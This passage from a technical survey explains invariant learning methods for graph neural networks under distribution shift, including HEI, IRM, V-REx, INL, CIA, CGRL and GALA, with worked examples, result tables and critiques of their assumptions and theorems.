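Yang and colleagues state two conditions for this to work. First, the neighbour pattern must add no information about the label once the invariant features are known. Second, for every variant feature, some grouping based on the neighbour pattern must show that the feature's relation to the label changes. The first condition rules out the failure described above, in which groups that follow the labels make an invariant feature look unstable.

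Yang and colleagues argue that the first condition holds because only the invariant features cause the label. Mao and colleagues' objection applies here. If the correct rule differs between homophilous and heterophilous nodes, the neighbour pattern does add information about the label, and HEI would penalise a feature that the model should use together with the pattern.

The table compares percentage accuracy on two graphs with low average homophily. Yang and colleagues split the test nodes at the median local homophily. All four rows use LINKX, a network that processes features and edges separately.

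| Method | Squirrel, higher half | Squirrel, lower half | arxiv-year, higher half | arxiv-year, lower half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.11 | 28.17 | 64.74 | 48.39 |
| EERM | 46.24 | 29.57 | 68.06 | 46.46 |
| CaNet | 46.45 | 29.74 | 66.88 | 47.91 |
| HEI | 48.82 | 31.21 | 66.53 | 49.33 |

On arxiv-year, EERM and CaNet gained on the higher half and lost on the lower half, while HEI gained on both. On the whole test sets, HEI improved on ordinary training by 3.8 points for Squirrel and 1.6 for arxiv-year. This test favours HEI because the test groups differ in the quantity it uses to form environments. All the methods gained little on homophilous citation graphs, where training and test nodes have similar neighbour patterns.

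SimRank was the best of the three similarity measures. On Squirrel it gave 40.92%, against 38.99% for raw features and 39.15% for averaged features. Changing the number of environments between 2 and 12 made little difference, especially from 6 upwards.

*Discovering Invariant Neighborhood Patterns for Heterophilic Graphs* (2024) also targets shifts in neighbour patterns but groups nodes with K-means, which puts each node in the cluster whose centre is nearest to the node's learned vector. HEI instead searches for the grouping that exposes the most instability.

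### Treating subgraphs of one graph as the varying conditions

A simpler option is to cut a large graph into pieces and treat each piece as a different environment. *Subgraph Invariant Learning Towards Large-Scale Graph Node Classification* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a clustering algorithm to split a Reddit graph of 232,965 nodes into 400 subgraphs and an Amazon graph of about 1.6 million nodes into 2,000. It trained on a fifth of the subgraphs from each graph and tested on others. Each subgraph is small enough to process on its own, so the method never needs the whole graph in memory.

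The stated goal is the predictor with the smallest error on its worst subgraph. The training loss does not compare errors between subgraphs, however. For a node with vector $x$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(x, \hat x_{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c}\exp\big(\text{sim}(x, \hat x_c)/\tau\big)} - \lambda\,\text{entropy}(x)$$

Here $\hat x_c$ is a learned vector that represents class $c$, $\hat x_{+}$ is the vector for the node's own class, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between classes. The first term pulls nodes of one class towards a common point, whichever subgraph they are in. The second encourages each vector to spread its values over many entries. An attention network builds the class vectors from nodes of each class, sampled across all the training subgraphs. This addresses a criticism in *CGRL* that dividing nodes into coarse environments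 doesn't by itself make classes compact and well separated.

The main assumption is that nodes of the same class can have the same representation in every subgraph. This is stronger than INL's assumption, which requires only that the representation have the same relation to the label. The subgraphs may also represent environments poorly. The algorithm clusters all the edges, not only the variant ones, so in a homophilous graph the subgraphs probably differ mainly in which classes they contain.

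Wang and colleagues added their method to six graph networks and tested them on four datasets, two of which were made by turning images into graphs. The F1 score rose in all 24 combinations, by 0.04 to 1.98 points out of 100. With a GCN on Reddit, it rose from 79.79 to 79.87 and its standard deviation across test subgraphs fell only from 26.43 to 26.03, so the method did little to even out performance between subgraphs there. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the method with others for distribution shifts, so we can't tell from these results whether their subgraphs are better environments than those inferred by INL, CaNet or HEI.

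## Training a predictor whose errors do not depend on the environment

Once a method has groups of nodes (environments) to compare, it can penalise a predictor for behaving differently across them. Work on graphs mostly uses three such invariance penalties, which differ in what they compare across environments. They come from general machine learning, where samples are treated as independent.

### Three penalties on one predictor

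Each method minimises the average of the losses $R^e$ over the training environments plus a penalty, multiplied by a strength that the user chooses.

IRM compares how each environment's loss responds to a shared classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a representation for which one classifier would be the best in every environment at once. This is hard to optimise directly, so their practical version multiplies the predictor's output by a number $w$, fixes $w$ at 1, and penalises the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to $w$:

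$$\text{average}_e\Big[R^e(f) + \beta\,\big(\nabla_w R^e(w f)\big|_{w=1}\big)^2\Big]$$

The gradient is zero in an environment if scaling the outputs slightly up or down would not lower the loss there.

V-REx compares the losses themselves:

$$\text{average}_e\, R^e + \beta\,\text{Var}_e(R^e)$$

Suppose a predictor's losses in two environments are 0.2 and 0.6. Their average is 0.4, and each is 0.2 away from it, so the variance is 0.04. With $\beta = 1$, the average plus $\beta$ times the variance is 0.44, which is lower than the total for a predictor with a loss of 0.45 in both environments. With $\beta = 10$, the first predictor's total rises to 0.80, while the second's stays at 0.45.

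INL's penalty, $\lambda\,\text{trace}(\text{Var}_e(\nabla_\theta R^e))$, measures how much the gradient of the loss varies between environments. The trace sums the variances over all the model's weights $\theta$, including those that produce the masks. Outside graph learning, this penalty is called IGA.

The regression with four neighbours shows how the penalties behave. The invariant feature $x$ predicts the label equally well in both regions, while the neighbours' average $\bar s$ has an offset of 0 in one region and 3 in the other. Suppose $x$ averages zero and has the same spread in both regions. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the region without an offset.

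| Predictor | Losses | V-REx variance | IRM gradients | IRM penalty | INL gradients for the weight on $\bar s$ | INL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ alone | 1.00, 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | −2, −2 | 0 |
| $0.2x + 0.8\bar s$ | 0.20, 5.96 | 8.3 | 0, 11.5 | 66.4 | 0, 14.4 | 51.8 |

All three penalties are zero for a predictor that uses only $x$ and large for the predictor that ordinary training would choose in the first region. Because the gradients are −2, putting a little weight on $\bar s$ would lower the loss in both regions. INL's penalty allows this because the two gradients are equal, so minimising the prediction loss still moves the predictor towards the variant feature.

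The strength of that pull depends on the penalty strength $\lambda$. If the two regions supply equal numbers of training nodes, the best weight on $\bar s$ under INL's objective is $1/(5.75 + 81\lambda)$, which is 0.174 without a penalty. At the strengths Li and colleagues chose, it would be 0.174 for the synthetic graphs ($\lambda = 0.0001$), 0.152 for ogbn-arxiv (0.01) and 0.012 for ogbn-proteins (1). Gradients in a real classifier have a different scale, so these numbers don't carry over, but they show that a penalty in the objective can have almost no effect.

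The penalties also differ when some environments have noisier labels. Suppose the noise in $y$ has variance 1 in one region and 4 in the other, perhaps because moderators label one field less consistently. Predicting from $x$ alone is still the right rule, but its losses are now 1 and 4, and its INL gradients are −2 and −8. V-REx and INL would both penalise it, while IRM's gradients would still be zero. INL's invariance assumption excludes this case because it requires the whole distribution of labels given the invariant subgraph to be the same in every environment, which may not hold for real labels.

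### What INL's guarantee needs

Li and colleagues support their method with two theorems. One characterises the ideal split. Among all functions $\Psi$ whose output has the same relation to the label in every environment, the optimal one, $\Psi^*$, keeps the most mutual information with the label, meaning that its output reduces uncertainty about the label the most. The other theorem links this split to the worst environment:

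$$\arg\min_{w,g}\; w \circ g \circ \Psi^*(G_v) \;=\; \arg\min_f\, \max_e\, R^e(f)$$

A predictor trained on the subgraph that $\Psi^*$ selects has the lowest worst-environment error that any predictor can have, provided two conditions hold:

1. Independence: the invariant subgraph $\Psi^*(G_v)$ is statistically independent of the rest of the ego-graph.
2. An uninformative environment: for every invariant $\Psi$, there is some environment where the rest of the ego-graph is unrelated to both $\Psi(G_v)$ and the label, and where $\Psi(G_v)$ has its usual distribution.

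The argument relies on that uninformative environment, where using the variant subgraph does not improve predictions. No predictor can therefore have a lower error there than the ideal predictor, which uses only the invariant subgraph. The ideal predictor's error is the same there as in the environment it is being compared with, so its worst error cannot exceed that of any other predictor.

Independence fails in Li and colleagues' own example. In their linear model, a node's label is the average of its neighbours' invariant features plus noise, and the variant feature is

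$$x^S_v = y_v + e_v + \epsilon_2$$

The variant feature contains the label, which contains the invariant average. If that average has variance 1, as each of the two noise terms does, and the offset $e_v$ is constant, the correlation between the invariant and variant parts is $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58. The synthetic Citeseer and Amazon graphs also violate the condition, because a small network generates their variant features from the label and the environment.

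If the variant and invariant subgraphs were independent, the data would also contain none of the spurious correlations that INL is meant to address. Li and colleagues' sufficiency assumption makes the label a function of the invariant subgraph plus noise that is independent of the whole ego-graph. A variant subgraph independent of the invariant one would therefore be independent of the label too.

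The theorem holds without this condition. The proof uses it only to calculate the error of the ideal predictor. Since that predictor ignores the variant subgraph, its error depends only on the joint distribution of the invariant subgraph and the label.

The theorem depends on having an environment where the variant feature is uninformative, and the linear model does not have one. Its variant feature equals the label plus an offset and noise, so it always holds some information about the label and comes close to uninformative only when the offsets vary enormously. If offsets are small everywhere, the theorem's conclusion is false. In the regression with four neighbours, the predictor $0.2x + 0.8\bar s$ has an error of 0.84 where the offset is 1, against 1.00 for $x$ alone. If no environment had an offset above 1, the variant feature would help in all of them, and the best worst-case predictor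 would use it. The guarantee therefore concerns shifts severe enough to make variant patterns useless or misleading in at least one environment.

It also takes $\Psi^*$ as given. Li and colleagues do not prove that minimising their objective finds $\Psi^*$ in general. For the linear model, they prove that driving the penalty to zero sets the weights on variant features and variant edges to zero. But the predictor in that proof already averages over the invariant and variant neighbours separately, so training only has to set four weights and does not have to work out which neighbours belong in which group.

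### Why the penalties can fail on a graph

*Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* drops the assumption that the network knows which neighbourhood matters. Its causal model gives each node an invariant feature $X_1$ and a variant feature $X_2$. Let $\hat A^e$ be the table of weights with which a GCN averages over neighbours in environment $e$. Then

$$Y^e = (\hat A^e)^k X_1 + n_1, \qquad X_2^e = (\hat A^e)^m\, Y^e + n_2 + \epsilon^e$$

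The label is the invariant feature averaged over $k$ steps, plus noise. The variant feature is the label averaged over $m$ steps, plus noise and an environment offset $\epsilon^e$. The network is not given $k$, the depth of the causal neighbourhood.

The proof uses a linear network. Each layer has one weight for a node's own value and another for its neighbours' values, as a simple attention network might, with separate weights for $X_1$ and $X_2$. The network can therefore average for $k$ layers and leave values unchanged in the others. The last layer adds the two results, weighted by $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The ideal solution has $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$ and exactly $k$ layers of averaging for $X_1$.

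Without a graph, the model reduces to $Y = X_1 + n_1$ and $X_2 = Y + n_2 + \epsilon^e$, and both IRM and V-REx can find the invariant solution. With $\theta_2 = 0$, IRM's gradient is proportional to $\theta_1^2 - \theta_1$, which is zero at $\theta_1 = 1$ in every environment.

On a graph, suppose the network averages over $s$ steps. With $\theta_2 = 0$, IRM's gradient is zero in environment $e$ only if

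$$\theta_1 = \frac{\big\langle (\hat A^e)^k X_1,\; (\hat A^e)^s X_1 \big\rangle}{\big\| (\hat A^e)^s X_1 \big\|^2}$$

or if $\theta_1 = 0$, which predicts nothing. The angle brackets denote a dot product. When $s = k$, the fraction is 1 everywhere. When the depths differ, it depends on how the nodes in each environment connect.

For example, suppose every node has two neighbours, but the nodes form separate triangles in one environment and long rings in the other. The label depends on two rounds of averaging, and the network does only one. In a triangle, one round gives all three nodes the same value, so a second round changes nothing and the best scale $\theta_1$ is 1. In a long ring, the second round brings in new nodes and shrinks the values further. If the features are independent between nodes with equal variance, the best scale there is 7/9, or 0.78. No single $\theta_1$ except zero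 satisfies IRM in both environments. V-REx can make the two losses equal with $\theta_1 = 2/3$, but this is not the best scale in either environment. INL's penalty cannot reach zero either, because the gradients for $\theta_1$ in the two environments differ by 4/27 at every value of $\theta_1$. A predictor that ignores the variant feature can therefore still look unstable because it has the wrong depth.

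The main theorem is that on such a graph the IRM and V-REx objectives have more than one solution, and some solutions have $\theta_2 \neq 0$. A GCN with a fixed number of layers has the further problem that it cannot learn the right depth if its designer picked the wrong one. An attention network could learn the right depth, but the penalties compare only losses or their gradients, which provide too little information to choose the averaging weights.

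This result describes which solutions the penalties permit, not what training usually does. The longer version of the analysis covers covariate shift, where the variant feature is unrelated to the label. Here, $\theta_2 = 0$ is still one of the V-REx solutions, but training is not guaranteed to reach it. For IRM, the solution never has $\theta_2 = 0$ at some wrong depths. These covariate-shift proofs minimise only the penalty. In practice, methods also minimise the prediction loss, which would discourage using a feature that is unrelated to the label.

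The proof's other assumptions are strong too. It covers a linear network with two features per node that predicts a number under squared error, while node classifiers are nonlinear and predict categories. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* lists INL among the methods its analysis covers, but the theorem is about IRM and V-REx. The example with triangles and rings suggests that INL's penalty has a similar weakness, although INL's edge masks give it another way to adjust which neighbours count.

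The result also appears to contradict a theorem by Wu and colleagues, who showed that reducing the variance of the losses, as EERM does, reduces the information that the environment adds about the label once the representation is known. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* attributes the conflict to a loose upper bound in their proof. That can only be part of the explanation, because if a valid upper bound reaches zero, the quantity it bounds must be zero too, however loose the bound is elsewhere.

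### Aligning nodes of the same class

The proposed remedy, CIA (Cross-environment Intra-class Alignment), compares representations instead of losses. For every pair of environments and every class $c$, it takes nodes $i$ and $j$ that both belong to class $c$ but come from different environments, and penalises the distance between their vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIA}} = \text{average over } e \neq e',\; c,\; (i,j) \text{ of } \big\|\phi(i) - \phi(j)\big\|$$

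Two machine learning papers from 2010 and 2016 might share technical vocabulary but differ in their citation counts. Training a network to give them similar vectors pushes it to keep the vocabulary and drop the citation counts. Under the causal model above, if we also assume that each class has the same causal pattern in every environment, minimising this objective leads to the ideal solution, including the right depth.

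CIA aligns representations more than invariance requires. Two papers can have the same relation to the label "machine learning" even if one is about learning theory and the other about robots, yet CIA pulls their representations together. In the extreme, the network can give every node the same vector, which makes the distance between representations zero and prediction impossible. This happened on a synthetic graph with four classes when the penalty's strength was 0.5, and after about 50 epochs accuracy had fallen to the 25% expected from guessing. The variance of the invariant representation within each class fell as the penalty grew, from 0.061 at a strength of 0.05 to 0.011 at 0.5. Aligning only pairs of directly linked nodes avoided the collapse.

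CIA also needs environment labels. CIA-LRA (Localized Reweighting Alignment) does without them by choosing pairs of same-class nodes that probably differ in their variant features and agree in their invariant ones. It considers only nodes within about two to six steps of each other and weights each pair by

$$w_{ij} \propto \frac{r^{\text{diff}}_{ij}}{d(i,j)\; r^{\text{same}}_{ij}}$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the number of steps between the nodes, $r^{\text{same}}$ is the difference in their shares of same-class neighbours, and $r^{\text{diff}}$ is the sum of the differences in their shares of neighbours from each of the other classes. CIA-LRA then rescales the weights to lie between 0 and 1.

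Suppose paper $i$ is about machine learning and sits two steps from each of two other machine learning papers.

| Paper | Machine learning neighbours | Computer vision neighbours | Operating systems neighbours | Weight of the pair with $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| $j$ | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.7/(2 × 0.1) = 3.5 |
| $k$ | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.4/(2 × 0.4) = 0.5 |

Before rescaling, CIA-LRA aligns $i$ with $j$ seven times as strongly as with $k$. Papers $i$ and $j$ have similar shares of machine learning neighbours, but their other neighbours are very different, so whatever their vectors have in common probably comes from their class. The method assumes that neighbours from other classes represent the variant part, which may not be true of a given graph. The weights also depend on neighbours' labels, so there is little information for setting them when few nodes are labelled.

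CIA-LRA adds an edge mask of the same form as INL's. On Cora, the full method averaged 65.42% over four splits. Removing the mask alone lowered this to 63.39%, and removing the term for other-class neighbours alone lowered it to 63.22%. IRM averaged 61.14% and V-REx 61.32%.

The main comparison uses the GOOD benchmark. The averages below cover ogbn-arxiv split by number of links and by time, Cora split by number of links and by vocabulary, a synthetic graph (CBAS) split by colour, and WebKB, a small graph of university web pages, split by university. All figures are percent accuracy on shifted test nodes.

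| Training method | Attention network, covariate shift | Attention network, concept shift | GCN, covariate shift | GCN, concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.74 | 59.57 | 57.52 | 60.75 |
| IRM | 57.59 | 59.46 | 57.12 | 60.84 |
| V-REx | 58.46 | 59.83 | 57.62 | 60.98 |
| IGA (INL's penalty) | 57.79 | 59.68 | 57.60 | 60.72 |
| CIA | 59.68 | 60.89 | 58.38 | 61.83 |
| CIA-LRA | 61.94 | 63.03 | 59.79 | 65.31 |

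IRM, V-REx and IGA hardly improve on ordinary training, even though GOOD supplies environment labels. The random groups that may have handicapped IRM and V-REx in Li and colleagues' experiments are therefore not the reason. IGA's results are the most direct evidence about INL's penalty by itself. Without INL's masks and inferred environments, the penalty changed average accuracy by between −0.03 and +0.11 points. If INL gains several points over ordinary training, nearly all of that gain must come from the masks, the environments or their combination with the penalty.

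CIA's gains are larger but come mostly from two graphs. With the attention network under covariate shift, CIA-LRA beat ordinary training by 10.0 points on CBAS and 7.1 on WebKB, but by only 0.3 on each arXiv split. WebKB scores also varied a lot between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points for ordinary training.

The results are consistent with the theory but do not confirm its explanation. CIA improved accuracy more with the attention network, which can adjust its averaging depth, than with the GCN. But on the synthetic graph with four classes, CIA raised accuracy from 33.6% to 37.0% using a single GCN layer, which has no depth to learn. Some of CIA's advantage must therefore have another source, perhaps vectors that cluster more tightly by class.

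### Class structure as a finer target

*CGRL* (Causal-Guided Representation Learning) takes tight clusters as the goal. Besides objecting that an ego-graph is too coarse a target, it argues that message passing keeps mixing vectors from different classes, and that a constraint across the whole graph may suppress local structure that helps to tell nearby nodes apart. The method therefore treats a node's vector as a mixture of a part shared with its class, $z_a$, and a part that overlaps with other classes, $z_r$. It trains them with two losses:

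$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}} = \text{average over same-class pairs of } \|z_{a,i} - z_{a,j}\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}} = \text{average over different-class pairs of } \max\big(0,\; \gamma - \|z_{r,i} - z_{r,j}\|\big)$$

CGRL pulls nodes of the same class together, as CIA does, but without regard to environment. It also pushes nodes of different classes at least $\gamma$ apart. Like CaNet, it has several message-passing branches with learned weights, and it adds a loss for reconstructing the ego-graph from the learned vectors.

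The method is motivated by a fluctuation during training that *CGRL* calls Info-Jitter. *CGRL* measures the mutual information between the vectors of all nodes and their labels at each epoch. On Cora, when the training and test nodes come from the same distribution, the mutual information rises and then settles for both a GCN and CaNet. When the training nodes have many links and the test nodes have few, it keeps fluctuating. *CGRL* attributes this to vectors that mix stable class structure with interference from other classes.

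The measurement could also be unsteady for a simpler reason. Training constrains the predictions for the training nodes but not for nodes unlike them, so small changes in the weights can move the vectors of shifted nodes in any direction. This can happen whether or not the model relies on a variant pattern.

Over the second half of training, jitter is the sum of the absolute changes in mutual information from one epoch to the next, and TailMI is the average mutual information. A good model should have low jitter and high TailMI. The table shows GCN results on Cora with artificial feature shifts and on the arXiv papers, where accuracy is measured on papers from 2018–2020. Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples.

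| Method | Cora accuracy | Cora jitter | Cora TailMI | Arxiv accuracy | Arxiv jitter | Arxiv TailMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.30 | 2.21 | 2.47 | 45.83 | 10.16 | 1.71 |
| IRM | 74.19 | 4.17 | 2.32 | 45.66 | 13.39 | 1.85 |
| Mixup | 92.77 | 0.85 | 1.76 | 46.09 | 3.07 | 1.41 |
| CaNet | 96.12 | 0.43 | 2.54 | 56.27 | 5.54 | 1.05 |
| CIA-LRA | 97.43 | 1.20 | 1.22 | out of memory | – | – |
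| CGRL | 99.14 | 0.40 | 2.62 | 59.45 | 5.09 | 1.94 |

CGRL has the highest accuracy on both graphs, but neither Info-Jitter nor TailMI reliably predicts accuracy. Mixup has the lowest Info-Jitter on the arXiv papers, yet it is barely more accurate than ordinary training. On Cora, CIA-LRA has half the TailMI of ordinary training, but its accuracy is 23 points higher. With an attention network on the arXiv papers, CGRL has more Info-Jitter than CaNet (6.56 against 4.56) but is still slightly more accurate. The evidence that CGRL works is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works by reducing Info-Jitter.

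On GOOD, CGRL also beat CIA-LRA in 15 of 16 comparisons. With a GCN, its accuracy on Cora under covariate shift in vocabulary was 69.01%, against 65.95% for CIA-LRA. The exception was CBAS under concept shift, where CGRL reached 85.29% and CIA-LRA 94.53%. CGRL also saves memory on large graphs by comparing each node with the average of its class and a small random sample of nodes from other classes, instead of comparing all pairs of nodes. CIA-LRA ran out of memory on the arXiv papers, on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes.

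### Models that stop responding when they should

A model can also become too invariant. CIA's collapse was obvious because accuracy fell to chance. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) reports a case that ordinary accuracy did not reveal.

They trained networks to find minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of edges that connects all the nodes of a graph whose edges have costs, and the network labels each edge as in the tree or not. An exact algorithm supplies the correct labels, so it is possible to prove whether an edit to the graph should change them. They used three kinds of edit:

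- Attaching a new subgraph by a single edge changes none of the original labels, because no cycle can pass through that edge.
- Attaching a new subgraph by two edges creates a cycle through old and new nodes. If the most expensive edge on the cycle was in the original tree, it drops out. Dong and Qin kept only the cases where this happened.
- Making an unused edge inside the original graph cheap enough brings it into the tree and pushes another edge out. This attaches nothing.

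Suppose the tree contains an edge of weight 7 between nodes $a$ and $b$. Someone then adds a path from $a$ to $b$ through new nodes, with edges of weight 0.4, 2 and 0.6. The tree should now use this path and drop the edge of weight 7.

The invariance training used only single-edge attachments and rewarded the network for keeping its predictions the same after an edit that could not change the answer. The table gives results for a graph transformer, a network that uses attention between all parts of the graph, on 16-node graphs with 16-node attachments. A response is a changed prediction for an edge whose correct label had changed.

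| Measure | Ordinary training | Three kinds of invariance training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly changed predictions after a single-edge attachment | 2.91% | 0.52–2.02% |
| Responses to a two-edge attachment | 97.6% | 66.0–79.0% |
| Responses to a cheaper edge inside the graph | about 99.5% | about 99.5% |

The training partly taught the network to ignore attached material, including attachments that changed the answer. Accuracy on unedited graphs was essentially unchanged, so someone who checked only accuracy and the easier inside edge would conclude that the network had become more stable with no drawback. On 64-node graphs accuracy also fell, which made the harm easier to see. A message-passing network lost some of its response at small penalty strengths and gained little invariance.

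Dong and Qin avoided this trade-off by splitting each graph into blocks, pieces that stay connected if any one node is deleted, and running the ordinarily trained transformer on each block separately. Attaching something by a single edge does not alter the original blocks, so the wrong changes disappeared, while accuracy and both response rates stayed at their earlier levels.

The drop from 97.6% to 66% is not an estimate of how much useful information INL or CIA discards, because node classification differs from this setting. The spanning-tree graphs are small and synthetic, their labels are exact and belong to edges, and there are no environments or features that merely correlate with the label. The training also specified exactly which edits the network should ignore, while INL has to use noisy groups of nodes to infer what varies.

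The training objective has the same weakness, though. An invariance penalty trains a model to ignore certain information, and only the prediction loss keeps it from ignoring information it needs. If that information matters for few of the training nodes, losing it barely affects average accuracy. Dong and Qin recommend testing with edits that have the same form as the training edits but change the correct answer. For a node classifier trained on copies of a citation graph with edited links, that would mean changing a paper's citations so that its correct subject area changes too. No algorithm can certify such an edit, so someone like an arXiv moderator would have to judge the new label.

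## When the data cannot tell the invariant part from the variant part

An invariance penalty compares environments, which methods such as INL try to infer from training data that mixes them together. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023), Chen, Bian and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this on graphs without further assumptions, because two different splits into invariant and variant parts can produce identical mixed data.

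### Two explanations of the same graphs

The proof uses very simple graphs, which Chen, Bian and colleagues call two-piece graphs. Each graph has a label $Y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and consists of an invariant piece $G_c$ joined to a variant piece $G_s$:

$$G_c = f_c\big(Y \cdot \text{Rad}(\alpha)\big), \qquad G_s = f_s\big(Y \cdot \text{Rad}(\beta_e)\big)$$

$\text{Rad}(\alpha)$ is $-1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $+1$ otherwise. The functions $f_c$ and $f_s$ each turn a sign into one of two shapes. For example, the invariant piece might be a house for $+1$ and a cycle for $-1$, and the variant piece a grid for $+1$ and a hexagon for $-1$. The invariant piece therefore mismatches the label at rate $\alpha$ in every environment, while the variant piece mismatches it at a rate $\beta_e$ that depends on the environment $e$.

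Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, and $\beta_e$ is 0.1 in one environment and 0.3 in another. With 1,000 graphs from each, the expected counts are as follows.

| Which pieces match the label | First environment | Second environment | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | 560 | 1,280 |
| Only the house or cycle | 80 | 240 | 320 |
| Only the grid or hexagon | 180 | 140 | 320 |
| Neither | 20 | 60 | 80 |

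Someone who knows which environment each graph came from can find the invariant piece by counting how often each piece disagrees with the label. The house or cycle is the invariant piece because it disagrees in 200 out of 1,000 graphs in both environments, while the grid or hexagon disagrees in 100 in the first environment and 300 in the second.

In the pooled data, each piece disagrees with the label in 400 of the 2,000 graphs. Suppose instead that the grid or hexagon disagreed with the label at a rate of 0.2 in every environment, and the house or cycle at rates of 0.1 and 0.3. The two middle rows would swap within each environment, but the pooled column would not change. An algorithm that receives only the pooled graphs must behave the same way in both cases, so if it picks the right piece in one, it picks the wrong piece in the other. Choosing at random would be right half the time.

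Choosing the wrong piece does not lower training accuracy, since either piece correctly predicts 80% of the pooled labels. In a new environment where the variant piece disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the invariant piece would still be right for 80% of the graphs, but the variant piece would be right for only 10%.

### How a wrong first guess spoils generated environments

Some methods create extra environments instead of inferring them. DIR and a similar method, GREA, split each training graph into an estimated invariant piece and an estimated variant piece. They then join the invariant piece of one graph to the variant piece of another and give the new graph the first graph's label. If the estimates are right, this removes the correlation between the variant piece and the label.

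Chen, Bian and colleagues work out what happens if the estimates of the invariant and variant pieces are swapped. In their example, the invariant piece disagrees with the label at a rate of 0.25, and the variant piece at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.15 when pooled. A swap is likely because the variant piece predicts the label better in the pooled data. The method then keeps each grid or hexagon with its label and attaches a house or cycle from a randomly chosen graph. Half of all graphs contain a house, so the attached piece agrees with the label only by chance. The variant piece's disagreement rate stays at 0.15, while the invariant piece's rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

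The new graphs therefore contain none of the true signal. Any penalty that compares them with the original graphs also gives misleading results, because the invariant piece now seems to change between environments and the variant piece seems stable.

### The two assumptions

Chen, Bian and colleagues propose two assumptions as the minimum for learning invariance without environment labels. The first, variation sufficiency, is that every variant subgraph changes its relation to the label somewhere in the training data. For every $G_s$ there must be two training environments $e_1$ and $e_2$ with

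$$P^{e_1}(Y \mid G_s) \neq P^{e_2}(Y \mid G_s), \qquad P^{e_1}(Y \mid G_c) = P^{e_2}(Y \mid G_c)$$

If the grid disagreed with the label at a rate of 0.1 in both environments, even perfect environment labels would not show that the grid was variant. The same would happen in a citation network if citing one survey stayed fashionable through all the training years.

Environment labels let a user check whether a particular feature varies, but not whether any variant feature has been missed, because a pattern that happened to be stable throughout the training data looks just like an invariant one. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies this problem in data without edges. Its criterion requires the differences between environments to expose every direction in which the variant features can vary, so data with many separate variant features may need many environments.

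Variation consistency concerns which piece has the stronger link to the label. Its formula is

$$H(C \mid Y) \neq H(S \mid Y) \quad \text{in every training environment}$$

where $C$ and $S$ are the hidden factors that produce the invariant and variant subgraphs. The entropy $H(C \mid Y)$ measures how uncertain $C$ remains once the label is known, so a lower value means a stronger link. For two-piece graphs, disagreement rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give entropies of 0.47, 0.72 and 0.88 bits. No two are equal, so the formula as printed allows the very example it should exclude. The surrounding text shows what Chen, Bian and colleagues mean, which is that the same piece must have the stronger link in all environments. The example breaks that rule, because the variant piece is stronger in one environment and weaker in the other.

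They consider the assumption realistic for molecules because, given how researchers collect data, a functional group and the molecule's scaffold are unlikely to swap which is stronger. With environment labels, a user could check the assumption for named features, but would then hardly need it. Without labels, nobody can observe the rates within each environment.

### An earlier example that satisfies both assumptions

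*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) had already proved a similar impossibility result for data without edges. Its example has two binary features, which can stand for the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. The table gives the share of images in which each feature disagrees with the label.

| | Shape, first environment | Shape, second environment | Colour, first environment | Colour, second environment | Pooled shape | Pooled colour |
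|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is invariant | 25% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Colour is invariant | 20% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 25% | 15% |

The pooled data are identical in both rows, including the shares of images in which both features agree with the label (63.75%) or neither does (3.75%).

Variation consistency does not resolve this example, although Chen, Bian and colleagues write that it does. Colour has the stronger link to the label in all four environments, so each row has a consistent ordering, and in each row the variant feature changes between environments. Both assumptions therefore hold in both rows. Variation consistency rules out cases where the ordering flips, but a learner would still have to know whether the stronger feature is invariant or variant.

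Lin and colleagues tested the example on images, with an extra test environment in which the variant feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. EIIL infers environments from the mistakes of an ordinarily trained model. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
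| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Training on the invariant feature only | – | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Ordinary training relied mainly on colour in both cases, and EIIL relied on shape in both. Each did well only in the case where that was the right feature to use. IRM, which had environment labels, did well in both.

### GALA's assistant model

Chen, Bian and colleagues' own method, GALA (Graph invAriant Learning Assistant), also starts from a model's mistakes. It extends CIGA, which looks for the subgraph that graphs of the same class have most in common. In two-piece graphs with rates of 0.25 and 0.15, two random graphs of the same class have the same invariant piece 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$) and the same variant piece 74.5% of the time, so CIGA would choose the variant piece.

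GALA changes which graphs it compares:

1. It trains an assistant model in the ordinary way on the pooled graphs. Ordinary training tends to pick up the strongest pattern, here the variant piece.
2. It separates the training graphs that the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. In a pool of 1,000 graphs, that gives about 850 and 150.
3. It trains the main model to extract subgraphs that match across the two groups within each class, and to predict the label from them.

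All 850 correctly classified graphs have a variant piece that agrees with the label, and none of the other 150 do. Two graphs of the same class from different groups therefore never share a variant piece, but they still share an invariant piece 62.5% of the time. In symbols, GALA solves

$$\max_{f_c,\, g} \; I(\hat G_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g \in \arg\max_{g'} \; I(\hat G_c^{p}; \hat G_c^{n} \mid Y)$$

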